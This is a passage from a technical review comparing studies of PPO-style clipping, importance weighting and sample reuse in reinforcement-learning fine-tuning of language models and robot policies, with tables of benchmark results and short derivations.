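where $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With their $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average deviation of 0.25, the second term is about $25\,\xi$, while the first can't exceed $\xi$. The guarantee is then negative, so it guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that the coefficient from the theorem would make the steps too small, and chose the threshold by experiment. Performance was sensitive to it.

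Markowitz and Staley did the reverse in their variant of PPO, which keeps the clip but doesn't correct for stale samples. With otherwise identical settings, it got more reward than PPO on the MuJoCo tasks and two other sets of simulated robot tasks. So removing either the correction or the clip can apparently improve PPO, as long as something still limits how far each batch moves the policy.

Clipping isn't always enough to keep training stable when batches are reused. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested variants of PPO that train on a window of recent batches, including stale ones. As a control, it gave ordinary PPO extra epochs on the newest batch to match the number of updates. The control kept pace at first but became unstable when matched to larger windows, while the variants stayed stable despite using staler samples. This suggests that repeatedly training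 on the same few samples is itself harmful, perhaps because the policy fits the noise in one batch.

### Why the robot results don't carry over directly

The GRPO runs in the previous section made between 1 and 16 updates per batch, against 320 in the original ablation. At $N = 1$ the clip does nothing. Even at $N = 16$, the setups differ in more than the number of updates, because *DeepSeek-R1* used each response once, while the robot policies trained on every sample 10 times. If repeated use is itself harmful, as the experiment with past samples suggests, a language model trained for one epoch largely avoids that harm.

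Ratios also leave the clipping range more often in robot control than in language models. A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, one for each joint motor, and the policy usually draws them from a normal distribution. The simulated humanoid has 17 motors, and if the policy treats their numbers as independent, the action's ratio is a product of 17 factors. If the mean of each number shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, a typical sampled action has a ratio of around 0.6 or 1.4, already outside PPO's range. Language models choose one token at a time, often with near certainty, and the ratio for a near-certain token can't rise much. Wang and colleagues found over 30% of ratios out of range on three robot tasks, while Yang and colleagues found the clip acting on two or three language-model tokens in 10,000. The two measures aren't the same, since an out-of-range ratio can keep its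 gradient, but that explains little of the thousandfold gap.

Another difference is that a robot policy begins with random weights and has to change almost completely, so developers choose learning rates that allow large changes. A pretrained language model already gives some good answers, and developers fine-tune it with much smaller steps. The results of Engstrom and colleagues suggest that clipping has less effect when the steps are smaller.

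These results don't show that it is safe to remove the clip when training a language model. A language model's responses can run to thousands of tokens, over which small changes in probability add up. The mismatch between sampling and training engines also doesn't arise in these robot experiments, where one program does both. The robot results also involve a critic, which GRPO lacks, and in most of these runs the critic trained on the same reused batches. Some of the instability that researchers attribute to the policy's drift may have come from the critic's training.

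## Language-model experiments that remove clipping and keep the number of updates

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) switched off PPO's clip while fine-tuning a language model on human preferences and saw no harm. They argue that large updates are less dangerous here than in games and robot control, because a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In their 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had more than 90%.

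The experiments used two base models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, and two datasets, one of Reddit posts to summarise and one of dialogues in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless reply. A reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the rewards. The clipping test used Llama on the dialogues. Removing the clip, along with a similar clip on the critic's loss, made no meaningful difference to the reward curve. The next test also removed the importance ratio and set $\lambda = 1$ in the advantage estimate, which leaves a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline, and the reward rose slightly, if anything.

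All the algorithms took two gradient steps per batch ($N = 2$). Clipping has no effect on the first step, and on the second the samples are only one update old. Across all pairings of model and dataset, the clip fraction averaged below 5% per batch. If that average includes the first step, the fraction on the second could have been almost 10%, but clipping still had little opportunity to help or hurt.

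With GPT-4 as the judge, the plain policy gradient won 52.3% of comparisons on Llama and PPO won 32.0%. We can't attribute this gap to the missing clip, because the plain version also had $\lambda = 1$, and in a separate test the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

That conclusion, from early 2024, was based on short responses. Replies to the dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens for the PPO model and 39.1 for the plain version. Later experiments on problems with checkable answers gave different results, partly because they removed different components.

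### Reweighting and gating

The importance ratio does two separate jobs in PPO's gradient, which for one token is

$$I(\rho, A)\; \rho\; A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

The factor $\rho$ reweights the token to correct for sampling from an older model. The indicator $I$ is a gate, which lets the token's gradient through or removes it. The gate uses the ratio only to decide between the two, so a developer can drop either job and keep the other:

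- **Weight and gate:** PPO and GRPO as published.
- **Weight only:** the objective $\rho A$ without the clip.
- **Gate only:** the plain log-probability loss with PPO's gate.
- **Neither:** the REINFORCE loss, applied to old samples as if they were new.

On a fresh batch at $N = 1$, all four variants give the same gradient. On older samples they differ, and "removing importance sampling" could mean either gate only or neither. Markowitz and Staley's PPO variant in the robot experiments was gate-only. Ahmadian and colleagues tested weight only and then neither, but not gate only.

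### Stale samples on mathematics problems

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the missing case. This is a different Yao from the one who studied the mismatch between sampling and training engines. The paper's main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty.

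They made the samples stale by delaying the transfer of new weights to the sampler. In one setting, the sampler received new weights only every 16 updates, and each batch waited 8 more updates before training used it. The batch at position $l$ in the queue is therefore $(l \bmod 16) + 8$ updates old, which ranges from 8 to 23. Each batch was used for only one gradient step, so strictly speaking $N = 1$. But 16 consecutive batches came from the same weights, as if one large rollout batch had been split into 16 mini-batches, with an added lag of 8 updates. The old probabilities came from the model version that generated the responses, so clipping could take effect.

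| Method | Ratio weight | Gate | Result on stale samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | yes | yes | stable |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | yes | yes | nearly identical |
| The same without the ratio weight | no | yes | nearly identical |
| The same with a range of 0.4 to 3.0 | no | yes | faster, and stable except on purely offline data |
| REINFORCE | no | no | collapse |

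The third and last rows differ in whether they use the gate, and only the run without it collapsed. The second and third rows differ in the weight, which had little effect. A narrow gate explains why: a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient only if its ratio is at most 1.2, so the weight increases that gradient by at most 20%. Yao and colleagues found similar patterns with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a tool-use task.

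They also repeated the test with GSPO, which uses one ratio per response, on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The learning curves with and without the ratio weight mostly overlapped. This result adds limited evidence because their upper limit on the ratio was 1.0008, so the weight could increase the contribution of a positive-advantage response that passes the gate by at most 0.08%.

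The wider range helped because GRPO's learning slowed as the samples got older and the clip removed the gradients of more tokens. Raising the learning rate did not have the same effect. GRPO with the usual range never caught up with the wide-range version at any of the three rates tested, which were between 0.000002 and 0.00001. In the offline test, where the model trained only on responses from its initial version, the wide range made learning faster but unstable.

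The learning-rate test compared GRPO with the wide-range version and left out plain REINFORCE. REINFORCE collapsed without ratio clipping when the other settings stayed the same, but a lower learning rate might have prevented this. Engstrom and colleagues got an unclipped robot policy to work by retuning it, mostly with much smaller steps. Gradient-norm clipping, with a threshold of 1, was on in all of the language-model runs and did not prevent the collapse.

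### A gate that also blocks corrections

PPO's clipping is one-sided, so it keeps the gradients that correct a move in the wrong direction. Yao and colleagues compared it with a two-sided version that removes the gradient of every token whose probability ratio is outside 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has a positive advantage, and updates on other tokens have lowered its probability from 0.10 to 0.03. The two-sided gate removes the gradient that would raise the probability again. In the experiments, training with the two-sided gate improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later, with or without the ratio weight.

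They then restored the corrective gradients only for tokens far outside the range, with ratios below 0.4 for positive advantages or above 3.0 for negative ones. This version balanced speed and stability better. So ignoring tokens that have moved too far isn't enough, and the gradients that bring them back also seem to help. Describing clipping as "discarding out-of-range tokens" leaves out these gradients.

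### Why plain REINFORCE can fail on old samples

Yao and colleagues don't regard REINFORCE as unsuitable for old samples in principle. They derive its update without assuming anything about where the responses came from. Suppose the model should gain reward while staying close to its current version $\pi_{\theta_t}$, with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. For the best such policy, the quantity

$$a_i = r_i - \tau\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

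has the same value for every response. A natural loss is therefore the sum of $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over pairs of responses. Before the first step the two log-probabilities are equal, so $a_i = r_i$, and the gradient of this loss points along

$$-\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. One step downhill on the loss is the REINFORCE update with a group baseline, whichever model wrote the responses.

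The derivation gives a reason to take the step, but it doesn't guarantee that many such steps lead to the best policy. Yao and colleagues show this with three possible actions, which earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. An old policy chose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so its average reward was 0.58. With many samples from that policy, the plain update changes each action's score in proportion to its old probability times its advantage:

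$$0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042.$$

The second action gains three times as much as the third because the old policy chose it more often. These amounts don't depend on the current policy, so they stay the same while training continues on the same samples. The model ends up choosing the second action every time, although the third is better.

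The ratio weight would fix this problem because, with enough samples, it turns the update into the true policy gradient at the current parameters. The gate fixes it by stopping the update early, so that the next batch can come from a newer policy. In the GSM8K experiments, the gate alone was enough. No run used only the weight, so the experiments don't show whether the weight alone would also have been enough.

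### Training only on correct responses

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the weight without the gate in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They started from RAFT, which samples several responses to each problem, keeps those with the highest reward (normally the correct ones) and trains the model to make them more likely. RAFT uses neither the weight nor the gate, and their version, RAFT++, adds both.

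When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems, adding the ratio weight to RAFT without the clip lowered the training reward, while adding both raised it. RAFT++, the version with both, averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, above RAFT's 52.3% and close to GRPO's 56.3%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the averages were 25.9% for RAFT, 27.6% for RAFT++ and 28.4% for GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues say this contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues. They suggest that clipping may be rare but acts on ratios far from one, where an unlimited update does the most damage. They don't report how large the ratios became, so this remains a hypothesis.

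The comparison probably used $N = 2$, because their standard setup had 1,024 problems per batch and mini-batches of 512. That gives two updates if mini-batch size is measured in problems and each batch was used for one epoch. But for the benchmark scores they tuned the batch size, mini-batch size and learning rate for each algorithm, so the RAFT and RAFT++ runs that differ by 3.8 points may not have had equal $N$. Their results also include a method called Reinforce, which scored 53.9% on the Qwen model. It has no baseline but keeps the ratio and the clip, so its score doesn't show how training without clipping performs.

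The results of the two studies on mathematics seem to conflict about which variant is safe. Plain RAFT, which uses neither importance weights nor clipping, trained steadily, while plain REINFORCE collapsed on stale samples. The experiments differ in the staleness of the samples and in the sign of the advantages, because RAFT trains only on its best responses.

A token that had a probability of 0.01 when the model sampled it shows why the sign matters. Per unit of advantage, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is $1 - p$ under the plain loss and $\rho(1 - p)$ with the ratio weight. Neither column of the table uses clipping.

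| Current probability | Ratio | Plain loss | With ratio weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |

A positive advantage makes the token more likely, which corresponds to moving down the table. Under the plain loss, the update shrinks as the token's probability rises. With the ratio weight, the update grows up to 25-fold before it shrinks, so the tokens whose probability has already risen most receive the largest updates.

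A negative advantage lowers the token's probability, moving it up the table. Here the plain loss is the dangerous one because its push never fades, even when the probability is almost zero, while the ratio weight makes the push shrink as the probability falls. PPO's gate stops the push close to the starting probability in both directions, at 0.012 for a positive advantage and 0.008 for a negative one.

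This fits both results. With only positive advantages, the plain loss has a mild effect and the ungated weight is harmful, as Xiong and colleagues found. With advantages of both signs, the plain loss keeps lowering the scores of tokens from wrong responses, which may have made REINFORCE collapse. Neither study measured these effects on token scores, and a model of a single token's score only roughly approximates a network with shared weights.

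Two other experiments by Yao and colleagues give this account some support. In one, they discarded wrong responses at random until these no longer outnumbered the correct ones. In the other, they gave more weight to responses with high advantages. Neither method has a clip or a ratio weight, yet on GSM8K both did about as well as the wide-range gate, including on stale samples. This suggests that the missing gate was not the whole problem, since changing the mix of responses solved it without a gate.

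### What could explain the disagreement

None of these studies repeated another's experiment with one thing changed, so the explanations have to come from comparing whole set-ups.

| Removed | Study | Age of samples in updates | Compared with keeping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Ahmadian and colleagues | 0 or 1 | no meaningful change |
| Gate | Xiong and colleagues | probably 0 or 1 | worse |
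| Weight | Yao and colleagues | 8 to 23 | nearly identical |
| Weight and gate | Ahmadian and colleagues | 0 or 1 | same or slightly better |
| Weight and gate | Xiong and colleagues | probably 0 or 1 | worse |
| Weight and gate | Yao and colleagues | 8 to 23 | collapse |

Staleness is the best explanation for the gap between Ahmadian's results and Yao's. Both used a learning rate of 0.000001 for these runs, so a model 8 to 23 updates away from its samples will normally have moved much further than one a single update away. But staleness doesn't explain why Xiong's result differs from Ahmadian's, since both studies removed the same component and probably used the same $N$ and the same standard learning rate.

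The reward differs between the two groups of experiments. A reward model gives graded scores, while an answer checker gives only right or wrong. The gate depends only on the ratio and the sign of the advantage, so the source of the reward can't affect it directly, but it could do so indirectly. Mathematics problems call for longer responses, up to 4,096 tokens in Xiong's runs, and a longer response has more tokens whose ratios can drift far from 1. Selecting only the correct responses, as RAFT does, removes the updates that make wrong responses less likely. Either of these could explain the disagreement at $N = 2$, but no experiment separates them.

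The starting model was central to Ahmadian's argument, but Yao's results count against that argument. Yao's runs started from instruction-tuned models, and REINFORCE still collapsed. A concentrated output distribution may keep each update small, but twenty small updates can add up. Yao's models were smaller than Ahmadian's, though, at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

The KL penalty may have protected Ahmadian's runs when clipping was removed. In that test, the reward included a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model, with a coefficient of 0.10. Yao's runs had no KL penalty. The penalty isn't designed to address staleness, but it discourages large changes of any kind. Measuring how much it helped would require removing the clip at several penalty strengths, which these studies did not do.

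Training may have been too short to reveal a failure. Ahmadian's dialogue dataset had about 112,000 training pairs, and the Llama runs used batches of 2,048, so one pass over the prompts takes about 55 batches, or 110 updates. Some of the collapses from engine mismatch appeared only after about 300 steps. A short run without clipping can therefore show that learning starts normally, but it is weak evidence about what happens later.

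### Replacing the clip with a smooth penalty

If something has to limit drift, it need not be PPO's clip. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, kept the ratio weight and replaced the gate with a quadratic penalty. Their algorithm, CFPO, maximises

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to the ratio is $A - |A|(\rho - 1)/\varepsilon$. The penalty's term is zero at a ratio of one, so CFPO at $N = 1$ also has the REINFORCE gradient. Away from one, the penalty behaves differently from the clip. The table shows the slopes under the penalty and the clip for an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

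| Ratio | Slope with PPO's clip | Slope with CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

PPO updates a token at full strength until its probability ratio reaches the clipping limit, then stops. CFPO weakens the update as the ratio approaches the limit and reverses it beyond the limit. It also applies a stronger correction than PPO to tokens that have moved in the wrong direction, whereas the two-sided gate removed that correction.

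Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. They reused each batch for $N$ passes, up to 16, with one update per pass, and compared GRPO with CFPO at the same $N$. GRPO generally learned faster at first. On the models without instruction tuning, GRPO collapsed at $N = 8$ for the two smaller sizes and at $N = 16$ for the largest. CFPO still worked at $N = 8$ for all three sizes but broke down at $N = 16$ for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. On instruction-tuned models, GRPO again became unstable with many passes, while CFPO stayed stable.

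The clip did not keep training stable at $N = 8$, and CFPO's penalty, a different limit on drift, did better with everything else unchanged. This is good evidence that the clip isn't essential, but weaker evidence for the particular form of the penalty. Because CFPO also slows down inside the clipping range, it takes smaller steps than GRPO after the first update on each batch, and its reward rose more slowly. GRPO with a lower learning rate might have stayed stable just as long. No run removed both the clip and the penalty, so the experiment can't show how soon training would have failed without either.

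CFPO did worse than GRPO on one benchmark, GSM8K, when used to train the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models without instruction tuning, apparently because the CFPO-trained models more often stopped mid-answer or switched to another language. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker instruction-following rather than worse reasoning, since they found no consistent advantage for GRPO on two harder benchmarks.

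In further tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO remained stable with eight mini-batches per batch and a single pass, but became unstable at about eight passes over the same samples. Four passes alone were stable, but adding mini-batches could still cause a collapse. It is therefore harder for clipping to keep training stable when the model trains repeatedly on the same responses than when each response is only a few updates old. The robot experiments with extra epochs also suggested this.

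Yao and colleagues tested two other substitutes on stale samples. Neither uses clipping or a ratio weight. The Kimi developers' method adds the squared difference between a response's current and old log-probabilities to the REINFORCE loss. Meta's method subtracts a baseline slightly smaller than the group mean. Changing the baseline doesn't affect the average gradient on fresh samples, but on stale samples the smaller baseline adds a pull toward the responses the old model wrote. With many samples, this pull becomes a KL penalty toward the old model. Yao and colleagues report that both methods worked in several off-policy settings.

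Çağatan and colleagues also returned to preference rewards, where removing the clip had seemed harmless. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a leave-one-out baseline, with either PPO's clip or CFPO's penalty, and with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model.

| Limit on drift | KL penalty | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | IFEval | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
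| Starting model | – | 5.22 | 59.59 | 0.603 |
| Clip | yes | 7.25 | 47.00 | 0.531 |
| Clip | no | 8.15 | 44.12 | 0.505 |
| CFPO | yes | 11.26 | 55.64 | 0.577 |
| CFPO | no | 11.55 | 54.20 | 0.572 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and IFEval measures how closely the model follows instructions. With the clip, responses grew longer during training and the model lost more of its earlier abilities than with CFPO. Removing the KL penalty lowered the average on general benchmarks by 0.026 with the clip and by 0.005 with CFPO.

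None of these runs collapsed, and the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rates were close, at 18.17% with the clip and 17.08% with CFPO when the KL penalty was on. The differences appeared only in other measurements. Ahmadian's test of clipping compared reward curves, which would not have shown such differences. The test supports the claim that the model could gain reward without the clip at $N = 2$, but not the claim that the choice of limit has no effect on the trained model.

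## Language-model experiments that change the number of updates and keep clipping

Several studies have trained language models with clipping at different values of $N$, which helps show whether clipping prevents sample reuse from harming the trained model. Their results range from a small gain in test accuracy to a loss of 17 points, and they are hard to compare because raising $N$ always changes something else as well.

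### What else changes with N

The table shows four ways to train on 1,024 responses.

| Method | $N$ | Responses per update | Updates | Uses of each response | Age of the samples at the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch, one update | 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One batch, four mini-batches | 4 | 256 | 4 | 1 | 3 updates |
| One batch, four full passes | 4 | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 3 updates |
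| Four fresh batches of 256 | 1 | 256 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Splitting the batch into four mini-batches makes the samples stale, but it also quadruples the number of updates and makes each gradient noisier, because each is averaged over only a quarter of the responses. Four full passes avoid the extra noise but train on every response four times. Either way, the model moves further per batch unless the developer lowers the learning rate. Adam rescales its steps, so an update from 256 responses moves the weights about as far as one from 1,024.

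Stopping both runs after the same number of updates doesn't solve the problem, because the run at $N = 4$ will have trained on only a quarter as many responses.

A fair test of staleness compares four mini-batches of 256 responses, split from one batch, with four fresh batches of 256. Both methods make four updates, average each gradient over the same number of responses and use each response once, so they differ only in the age of the samples. However, the fresh batches need four rounds of sampling, and few studies include them.

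### On-policy runs with matching mini-batches

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ran all four versions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and coding problems with a clipped variant of GRPO and no KL penalty. Their baseline sampled 16 responses to each of 64 problems, which happens to give 1,024 responses, and made one update on them. (They drop problems on which all responses get the same reward, so the updates used somewhat fewer.)

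He and colleagues first raised the number of updates per batch, $N$, to 2 and 4, by splitting the batch in one set of runs and by repeating passes in another. In all four runs, entropy fell to very small values within a few training steps, and test performance then no longer improved consistently. The on-policy baseline improved more slowly but ended higher. After 2,700 rollout batches, it scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The paper plots the other runs' scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

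In control runs with fresh batches of 256 or 512 responses and one update per batch, entropy did not collapse early, and both runs eventually overtook the runs at $N = 4$ and $N = 2$ with the same mini-batch size. Small mini-batches were therefore not the main problem. Another run supports this conclusion. It sampled 4,096 responses at a time and split them into four mini-batches of 1,024, so each update used as many responses as the baseline's. Entropy still collapsed early, perhaps even faster than with the smaller batch.

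He and colleagues count one training step per rollout batch, so at any given step a run at $N = 4$ has made four times as many updates as an on-policy run. The extra updates alone account for some of its faster loss of entropy per step. But the runs with reuse lost their entropy within a few steps, while the on-policy runs continued for far longer without a similar collapse, so the extra updates probably don't explain the whole difference.

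He and colleagues hypothesize that stale data are the main cause, and their controls support this well. All these runs used the clipped loss, so they are also the best evidence that clipping does not prevent all the harm from reusing samples.

Two other measures slowed the loss of entropy and improved test results, although entropy still fell faster than in on-policy training. One was an adaptive entropy bonus, a term in the loss that rewards a more spread-out distribution and whose strength adjusts during training. The other was a higher upper clip limit. The released model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B used $N = 2$ with the adaptive bonus and scored 69.8% on AIME 2024 and 52.3% on AIME 2025. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained on-policy, scored 70.2% and 54.6%. A run with some reuse can therefore come close to on-policy scores, though these two models differ in more than $N$.

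### A large loss from two half-batch updates

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Explore More, Drift Less* that their model performed much worse with a very mild form of sample reuse. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing and running code. Their recipe, CANOPY, runs for 90 rounds. In each round, it samples 32 new attempts at each of 90 tasks and makes one update on all 2,880 attempts.

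The training log is consistent with the proof for $N = 1$. The loss included PPO's clip with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but the clip fraction and the measured KL divergence between the old and current policies were both exactly zero at all 90 updates. Pu and colleagues conclude that every importance ratio was one. There could still be a mismatch between the two engines, SGLang and Megatron. The exact zeros suggest that Megatron computed both sets of probabilities, in which case the log wouldn't show one.

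For comparison, they retrained the model with two mini-batches per rollout batch, so $N = 2$. The resulting model completed 62.1% of the test tasks, compared with 79.5% for the model trained with $N = 1$. The samples used in each second update were only one update old. On average, clipping removed the gradient of 0.15% of tokens, and the KL divergence between the old and current policies was only 0.00016.

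Pu and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the 17.4-point gap to staleness alone, because the run at $N = 2$ also made 180 updates instead of 90, averaged each gradient over half as many attempts and changed Adam's running averages. They say that separating the causes would need at least two more control runs. The model moved little between the two updates, so doubling the number of updates at an unchanged learning rate seems at least as likely a cause as staleness.

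They also trained each version only once. They estimate that evaluation noise is about half a point, far too little to explain the gap, but with one run per version they can't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

By the end of training, entropy was 0.036 at $N = 2$ and 0.217 at $N = 1$. The loss of entropy can't fully explain the lower score at $N = 2$ either. In another run at $N = 1$, Pu and colleagues removed the KL penalty toward the starting model. Entropy fell to 0.038, but the model completed 72.5% of tasks, 10 points more than at $N = 2$. Using $N = 1$ does not guarantee stability, however. The gradient norm in this run had reached 47,000 by the last step, compared with 0.014 in the main run.

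### Similar accuracy but less variety

Raising $N$ did much less harm in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They collected 16 responses to each of 256 problems per rollout batch and split the batch into one, two or four mini-batches. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem.

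| $N$ | Share of attempts correct | Share of problems solved at least once | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.12% | 74.39% | 0.118 |
| 2 | 44.76% | 73.21% | 0.023 |
| 4 | 44.99% | 71.26% | 0.018 |

More updates raised the reward on the training problems, but average test accuracy rose by less than one point. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell by about three points. Average accuracy can rise while Pass@64 falls because a model with lower entropy gives less varied answers. It may solve a familiar type of problem on nearly every attempt but never find the unusual approach that another problem needs.

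Although the average stayed stable, accuracy on individual benchmarks changed substantially. From $N = 1$ to $N = 4$, it rose from 64.4% to 75.4% on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, and fell from 78.1% to 72.1% on MATH500. A developer who tested on only one of these would draw the wrong general conclusion about reuse.

Whether entropy rose or fell depended on the clip range. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy fell, and more updates per batch made it fall faster. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose, and more updates made it rise faster. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens with a positive advantage gain more probability before clipping stops the increase. The clip range has no effect with one update per batch ($N = 1$).

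There are several possible reasons why two updates per batch cost Pu and colleagues 17 points while Jin and colleagues saw a slight gain. One is how they chose the model to test. Pu and colleagues tested the model from the last training step, whereas Jin and colleagues tested the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025. If a run deteriorates late in training, the second method picks an earlier model and misses the decline. (AIME 2025 is also one of the five benchmarks in the average.)

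The training data also differed. CANOPY's runs used nearly the same 90 tasks in every round, so narrow habits had many chances to grow stronger. Its learning rate stayed at 0.000003, three times the peak rate in the mathematics runs, which lowered theirs during training. A higher learning rate makes each additional update on a batch more harmful. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

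### Runs that deteriorate with the clip on

Some runs that reuse samples fail outright. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The training used a critic, a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a small KL penalty.

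One experiment used batches of 512 split into mini-batches of 128, so $N = 4$. The success rate, averaged over three runs, rose to a competitive level and then dropped sharply. The clip fraction and the KL divergence increased at the same time, so the clip was removing more gradients as training failed, but this didn't prevent the collapse. PPO also collapsed in the paper's main experiments, which used $N = 2$.

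Li and colleagues blame off-policy updates for PPO's failure, but they report no run at $N = 1$, so their results don't show that on-policy PPO would have succeeded. A poor critic could cause problems at $N = 1$ too. In one failed run, the critic's advantage estimates became highly variable between steps 250 and 300, and the share of valid search commands collapsed. Li and colleagues interpret the later explosion of the gradient norm as a consequence.

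In samples from just before the collapse, most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search command. These symbols aren't part of the reasoning, but the search tool can't read the command without them, so a small drift in their probabilities can ruin an entire attempt. Gradient-norm clipping delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

The same paper proposes a modified PPO that stayed stable at $N = 4$. It computes one importance ratio per turn instead of one per token. It also measures the length of the gradient vector that the clip removes from a mini-batch, and divides the remaining gradient by that length if it exceeds 1. Heavy clipping therefore shrinks the step for the whole mini-batch, including the unclipped tokens. Four updates per batch can work on this task when PPO's clip is not the only limit on them.

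*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does include an on-policy comparison, training language models with clipped GRPO on samples of different ages. On-policy training remained stable. With older samples, entropy fell faster, clipping removed the gradients of more tokens, and training became less stable, sometimes collapsing suddenly. A rising clip fraction may therefore only reflect how far the model has moved from its samples, and is not evidence that clipping is keeping training stable.

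### What reuse saves

The benefit of reusing samples depends on what a developer would do otherwise. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* found that sampling took 65–72% of step time. Suppose one round with 1,024 responses takes 20 minutes, with 14 spent on sampling and 6 on computing gradients. Four updates then take the following times.

| Method | Responses sampled | Time for four updates |
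|---|---|---|
| Four fresh batches of 1,024 | 4,096 | 80 minutes |
| One batch of 1,024, four full passes | 1,024 | 38 minutes |
| One batch of 1,024, four mini-batches | 1,024 | 20 minutes |
| Four fresh batches of 256 | 1,024 | 20 to 62 minutes |

Four passes cut the time per update by about half and the number of samples by three quarters. Further passes save less and less. Each update still needs 6 minutes of gradient computation, so the time per update cannot fall below 30% of the on-policy time.

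Splitting a batch into mini-batches takes even less compute, since the software processes each response only once. But it needs as many samples as four fresh batches of 256, and it saves time only because large batches use the hardware better. In the best case, a batch of 256 takes a quarter as long to sample as a batch of 1,024, and the two methods take equally long. In the worst case, the longest response determines the sampling time, so each small batch takes 14 minutes and the total is 62 minutes.

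These savings are per update, and an update on stale samples may improve the model less than one on fresh samples. In CANOPY's main run, 90 updates took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, so another 90 on fresh batches of the same size would have taken roughly 42 more hours. The run with two half-batch updates per batch avoided that extra sampling, but its model after 180 updates was much worse than the on-policy model after 90.

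The other studies suggest that reuse helps mainly in short runs. Jin and colleagues got a higher training reward from the same number of samples with reuse, and He and colleagues found on-policy training slower at first but better in the end. A developer limited to a few hundred rollout batches might reasonably choose $N = 4$. For a run of several thousand, the early lead matters less than whether the model keeps improving.

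### How much of the cost comes from the clip

All these comparisons used clipping, so they don't show how much harm sample reuse would do without it. In principle, clipping could have prevented most of the harm, prevented none of it, or even caused some.

Jin and colleagues also trained a model without the clip, apparently at $N = 4$. It got 44.95% of attempts right and solved 71.97% of problems at least once, almost the same as the 44.99% and 71.26% with the clip. They conclude that removing the clip does not make training unstable when the number of off-policy updates is small. Final entropy was 0.067 without the clip and 0.018 with it, so the usual clip range seems to have made entropy fall further.

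This comparison covers one model at one value of $N$, and a run without the clip at $N = 16$ could behave very differently. The scores again come from the best checkpoint, which could hide a late collapse in either run. Separating the effect of $N$ from the effect of clipping requires changing both. Alibaba's Qwen team and the developers of an algorithm called LGPO have done this, testing several values of $N$.

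## Experiments that change both updates and clipping

Two studies compared language model training with and without clipping at several values of $N$, the number of updates per batch. Both found that removing the clip can destabilise training at $N = 2$. At $N = 1$, where the clip has no effect, training was stable in one study and collapsed in the other.

### Fixed mini-batches on a 30-billion-parameter model

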